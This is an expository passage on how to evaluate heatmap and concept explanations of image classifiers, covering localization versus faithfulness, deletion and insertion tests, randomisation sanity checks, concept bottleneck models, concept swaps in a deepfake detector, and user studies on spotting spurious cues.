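Better CAVs and layers without outlier tokens make a concept map more accurate about where a signal is, but they don't show whether the classifier's answer depends on the highlighted region. Two common measures of a heatmap are localization accuracy and faithfulness. Localization accuracy is how well the heatmap matches a region that people have outlined, such as a tumour. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model's output depends on, and testing it requires changing the image or the activation and running the model again.

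A map can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 10 for a bone disease, and four regions contribute to it separately:

| | Lesion | Bone around it | Hospital tag | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Heat in map A | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Heat in map B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |

Map A has far better localization accuracy because its brightest spot and most of its heat are on the lesion. But the network relies mainly on the tag, which is dark in map A.

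### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the regions from brightest to darkest and records the classifier's score after each step. With map A, the order is lesion, bone, background, tag, and the score falls from 10 to 9, 6, 6 and 0, an average of 5.25. With map B, the score falls to 4, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1.25. A lower average is better because it means the most influential regions are the brightest. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the brightest regions first, so a higher average is better. Map A averages 4.75 and map B averages 8.75.

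A deletion test of a concept map requires choosing which output to record, such as the concept score or the class score. p-CLM makes its maps by covering patches and measuring the drop in the concept score, so the maps should do well in a deletion test that records that score. That result would not be evidence that the classifier relies on the highlighted region to predict the class, as the gulls in the ferry example showed.

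In a real photograph, something has to replace the removed pixels. The usual objection, which also applies to p-CLM's black squares, is that the altered photograph is unlike any training image, so the score may fall for that reason alone. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the replacement matters by applying more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The replacements included noise, a single value, and values from the surrounding area. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed a great deal with the replacement.

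Even with a linear classifier, which pixel matters more can depend on how the test changes the pixels. For example, if the score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and an image has $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$, setting the first pixel to zero changes the score by 6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 3. Adding 0.5 to the first pixel changes the score by 0.5, and adding 0.5 to the second changes it by 1.5, so the second pixel now matters more. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value get the best deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros. Plain gradients get the best score when the test adds random noise.

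Rankings were more stable in the insertion test, but because of a flaw in the test. It begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything the network normally processes. A map can therefore score well by making the image recognisable quickly. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images that were still fairly normal.

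Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image normal. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the whole image. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that makes the activation of its second-to-last layer zero, and this improved the trade-off between the two goals. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes another remedy, ROAR, which retrains the classifier after each removal step so that altered images are no longer unfamiliar. However, the retrained classifier may rely on different evidence from the original.

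### Networks with random weights

A simpler check is to randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working back layer by layer. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which sums the channels of a late layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, stayed the same however many layers were randomized.

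In a second test, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although the network did no better than chance on new images. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

The appearance of maps from other methods was also misleading. One method multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, and the outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the outline is present in the pixel values. The signs of the products had changed almost immediately, but this change was not visible in a map that showed only their size.

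*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. It uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks that learn to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the relevant object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. Maps can differ less when a photograph has one main object, which may explain part of the earlier failure. Passing either version of the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights in some way, so Map A in the X-ray example could pass and still miss the tag.

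### Better overlap with brain tumours

A training method can improve localization without an equally clear improvement in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They trained one version normally and another to also keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent, so that the map of a flipped or cropped scan matched the flipped or cropped map of the original. They used radiologists' tumour outlines only to score the maps, not for training.

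| Average over five test groups | Ordinary training | Consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole image regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved for all three tumour types, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which is better for insertion but worse for deletion, and the third test did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that the better overlap is no evidence of greater faithfulness. Both rises would also be expected if the second network stayed more confident on damaged scans, whatever its maps highlighted. Because the maps come from two networks, the comparison reflects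 the networks' behaviour as well as the quality of the maps.

For pituitary tumours, both networks were about 94 to 95% accurate, yet only 3% and 5% of the heat fell inside the tumour. The coarseness of the maps may partly explain this, because the layer behind them has only 12 by 12 positions for a scan 384 pixels wide. But the networks may also use evidence outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type in this data set can be predicted from such evidence, including the choice of slice. The study used one data set, one kind of network and one random seed, so it can't establish how often the two kinds of score diverge.

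### A blob in the middle as a competitor

Any heatmap will overlap with some objects by chance, especially when the object is in the centre of the photograph. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, therefore compared heatmaps with three controls that don't use the classifier: random values, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the photograph. Their classifier detects AI-generated pictures among customers' photographs of products. They tested the maps on 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had altered one area, and on 60 fully generated pictures.

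The causal test blurred the highlighted regions in order and measured how much more the detector's score fell than with the random map. The overlap test used average precision, which is high when a map ranks the pixels in the edited area above the rest.

| Map | Extra fall in the score, edited photographs | Overlap with the edited area |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0 | 0.170 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 (uncertain) | 0.462 |
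| Edges | 0.015 (uncertain) | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble, their own method | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition, their own method | 0.045 | 0.138 |

The centre blob had nearly the best overlap but did not reliably beat the random map in the causal test, and on the generated pictures it did worse. Occlusion, which covers the picture patch by patch, had a strong causal result but much less overlap than the blob. Pool decomposition beat the random map in the causal test although its overlap was lower. Of the 17 maps, including the two fixed controls, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 on generated pictures. No variant of Grad-CAM had a positive advantage on either set.

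These results come from one detector and one kind of replacement. With an earlier detector that labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs "real", no map measurably outperformed the random one. When Kuturin and colleagues tested that detector using each channel's average as the replacement instead of blur, the advantage of their region-based methods changed sign. The choice of blur may also have helped occlusion, which used blur to make its maps.

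The most important cue in this project was image compression, which leaves traces all over a picture, so a heatmap could not outline it. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. A detector trained on these files scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after the researchers saved the generated test images as WebP too. The drop showed that the detector had relied on differences in compression.

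### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with named concepts built in. One part predicts concepts such as "black wing" from the image, and a second part predicts the class from those concept scores:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Although $f$ receives only the concept scores, this doesn't settle whether the classifier uses the concepts, because a score labelled "black wing" can carry information about the class that has nothing to do with wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Each model used only one of ten medical concepts. Training $f$ and $g$ together gave an average error of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80,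 so the concept score must have contained additional information about the grade. Training the two parts separately mostly removed this advantage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for concepts in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and maps for "leg colour" missed the legs, even with separate training. The researchers caution that the heatmap methods may themselves be unsuitable for these models.

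In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues covered parts of birds in images and measured the change in the concept prediction. Covering the part a concept describes changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The model could predict a tail's colour with the tail covered, presumably from the rest of the bird. On everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls, the gap was larger (0.144 against 0.095).

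Raman and colleagues also trained models on artificial pictures in which the shape at one location doesn't predict the shape at another. Covering the relevant shape changed the prediction by 0.500, compared with 0.052 for an irrelevant one. But when they searched for the most damaging changes to pixels outside the concept's region, they could move the prediction across its full range from 0 to 1. A network can therefore pass a covering test and still be sensitive to irrelevant pixels. Deeper networks were more vulnerable to these changes, even when the receptive field stayed the same size.

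The training labels may explain why the bird models behave so badly. In the usual version of CUB, all images of a species have the same concept labels, so a photograph of only a bird's head can be labelled as having a yellow leg. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained models on 10,000 pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card and accurate labels for each picture. For most concepts, 70 to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card. When all pictures of a class showed the same three cards, most maps no longer singled out the correct one. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart.

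*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the birds. It used a network in which each position depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a concept's peak, the position where it scores highest, can be traced to an exact patch. With species-wide labels, 80% of the peaks for head concepts were near the head, but only 18% of those for body concepts were near the body. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head identifies a species well, so if every bird of a species has the same labels, the network can predict all of those labels from the head. Even with labels for each photograph, only 8% of the peaks for tail concepts and 4% of those for leg concepts were in the right place.

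They then blurred parts of the birds. They tested both the patch-based network and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector and computes the concept's score from that vector. Both models were trained on species-wide labels.

| Average fall in the concept score after blurring | Patch-based network, scores from −1 to 1 | Concept embedding model, scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
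| The part the concept describes | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | about 0.28 | about 0.03 |
| A random area | about 0.08 | about 0.02 |

Blurring the part hardly changed the embedding model's concept scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the scores would be almost no help in explaining those changes. In the patch-based network, the scores clearly depended on local evidence, but often on the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

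Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much information about the species the concept scores contain. A classifier given only the true concept labels for each photograph was right 37.5% of the time. A linear classifier was right 72% of the time when given a ResNet-50's concept scores and 43% when given the patch-based network's. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that most of the additional information comes from the wider context that ResNet-50 can use. The true labels are noisy, so 37.5% is a rough reference point, not a strict limit.

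### Swapping concepts between two images

One can also change the concept inside the network instead of covering pixels. If the class score depends on a concept, changing only that concept's share of the activation should change the prediction.

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (*Why Fake?*, 2026) tried this on a network that detects deepfakes (faces manipulated by software). They looked for 16 concepts in a late layer without using concept labels. For each concept they learned two vectors. One detects the concept, as a CAV does, and the other, $s_i$, is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept is present. They then named the concepts, for example "fake mouth" and "real nose", by comparing the maps with facial regions and looking at examples.

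They write an activation as a neutral part $a_0$, where every concept detector is exactly at its threshold, plus an amount $u_i$ of each concept:

$$a = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{16} u_i\, s_i$$

The swap keeps the neutral part of one image, the source, and inserts the amounts from another, the target:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_0^{\text{source}} + \sum_{i=1}^{16} u_i^{\text{target}}\, s_i$$

The remaining layers then process this new activation. In 87.34% of cases, the network made the same prediction as for the target image. In a second test, adding or removing selected concepts corrected 99.8% of the network's mistakes.

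This is stronger evidence of use than a heatmap, because it changes the concepts directly and measures the effect on the predicted class. The first figure needs a baseline, though, because about 78% of the test images were fake. If the researchers drew the pairs at random from this mix, the two images would belong to the same class about 66% of the time, so even a swap with no effect would often seem to succeed. Pairs with opposite predictions would be a clearer test. The 99.8% result shows that these directions can steer the network, but not that the selected concepts caused the original mistakes. An activation assembled from two faces may also be as unusual for the later layers as a photograph with a black patch is for the whole network.

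### Can people find a shortcut they don't expect?

Most people who use heatmaps hope to find problems they don't already know about. To test whether heatmaps can reveal such problems, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with known faults. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

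On X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps usually highlighted it. But a normal network's maps of the same images also highlighted the tag, although that network didn't rely on it. The background blur was hard to detect with any of the heatmap methods. On images without the cue, the maps of faulty and normal networks differed to some extent, but a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

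Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the conditions included a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
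|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who received only predictions and a warning trusted the normal network less than the faulty one. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, so people doubted it but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. TCAV requires someone to choose the concept in advance, so this success depended on already suspecting the right cue.

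*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a common score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. A high score would not show whether people notice the difference.

### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

Colin and colleagues used a stricter measure of understanding. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images with the classifier's predictions and, for most groups, heatmaps. Participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without heatmaps. A utility of 1.2 means that people who had learned with heatmaps were right 1.2 times as often as those who had learned without them. One control group received maps that highlighted visually striking areas regardless of the classifier.

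| Maps during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM helped most. In the second of three sessions, people's predictions were 86% accurate with Grad-CAM maps and 66% accurate without maps. The maps helped less with leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify. In the third task, the classifier had misclassified half of the ImageNet photographs, and no method improved people's predictions.

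The difference between the tasks makes sense, since a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In the husky and wolf task, the location was nearly enough to work out the rule. Colin and colleagues found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help. Measures of how complex a map was and how hard its highlighted content was to recognise predicted failures better.

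Concept explanations could supply the missing "what", but recent user studies mostly measure whether people recognise a concept. In the study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 people matched highlighted concepts to sets of examples and described each recognisable concept in one or two words. The researchers then measured how similar the descriptions were. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether groups of ten images showed an interpretable concept, and the researchers compared concepts shown with and without highlighted regions.

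In the *MorphoSHAP* (2026) study, participants saw a heatmap and only the part of the photograph it selected, and had to name the object. Each person completed five trials for each of four heatmap methods, and the design prevented competing methods from gaining an advantage by revealing a larger area. The study measures whether a map selects a recognisable part of the picture, so a map that marked the horse would do well even if the classifier had relied on the source tag beside it.
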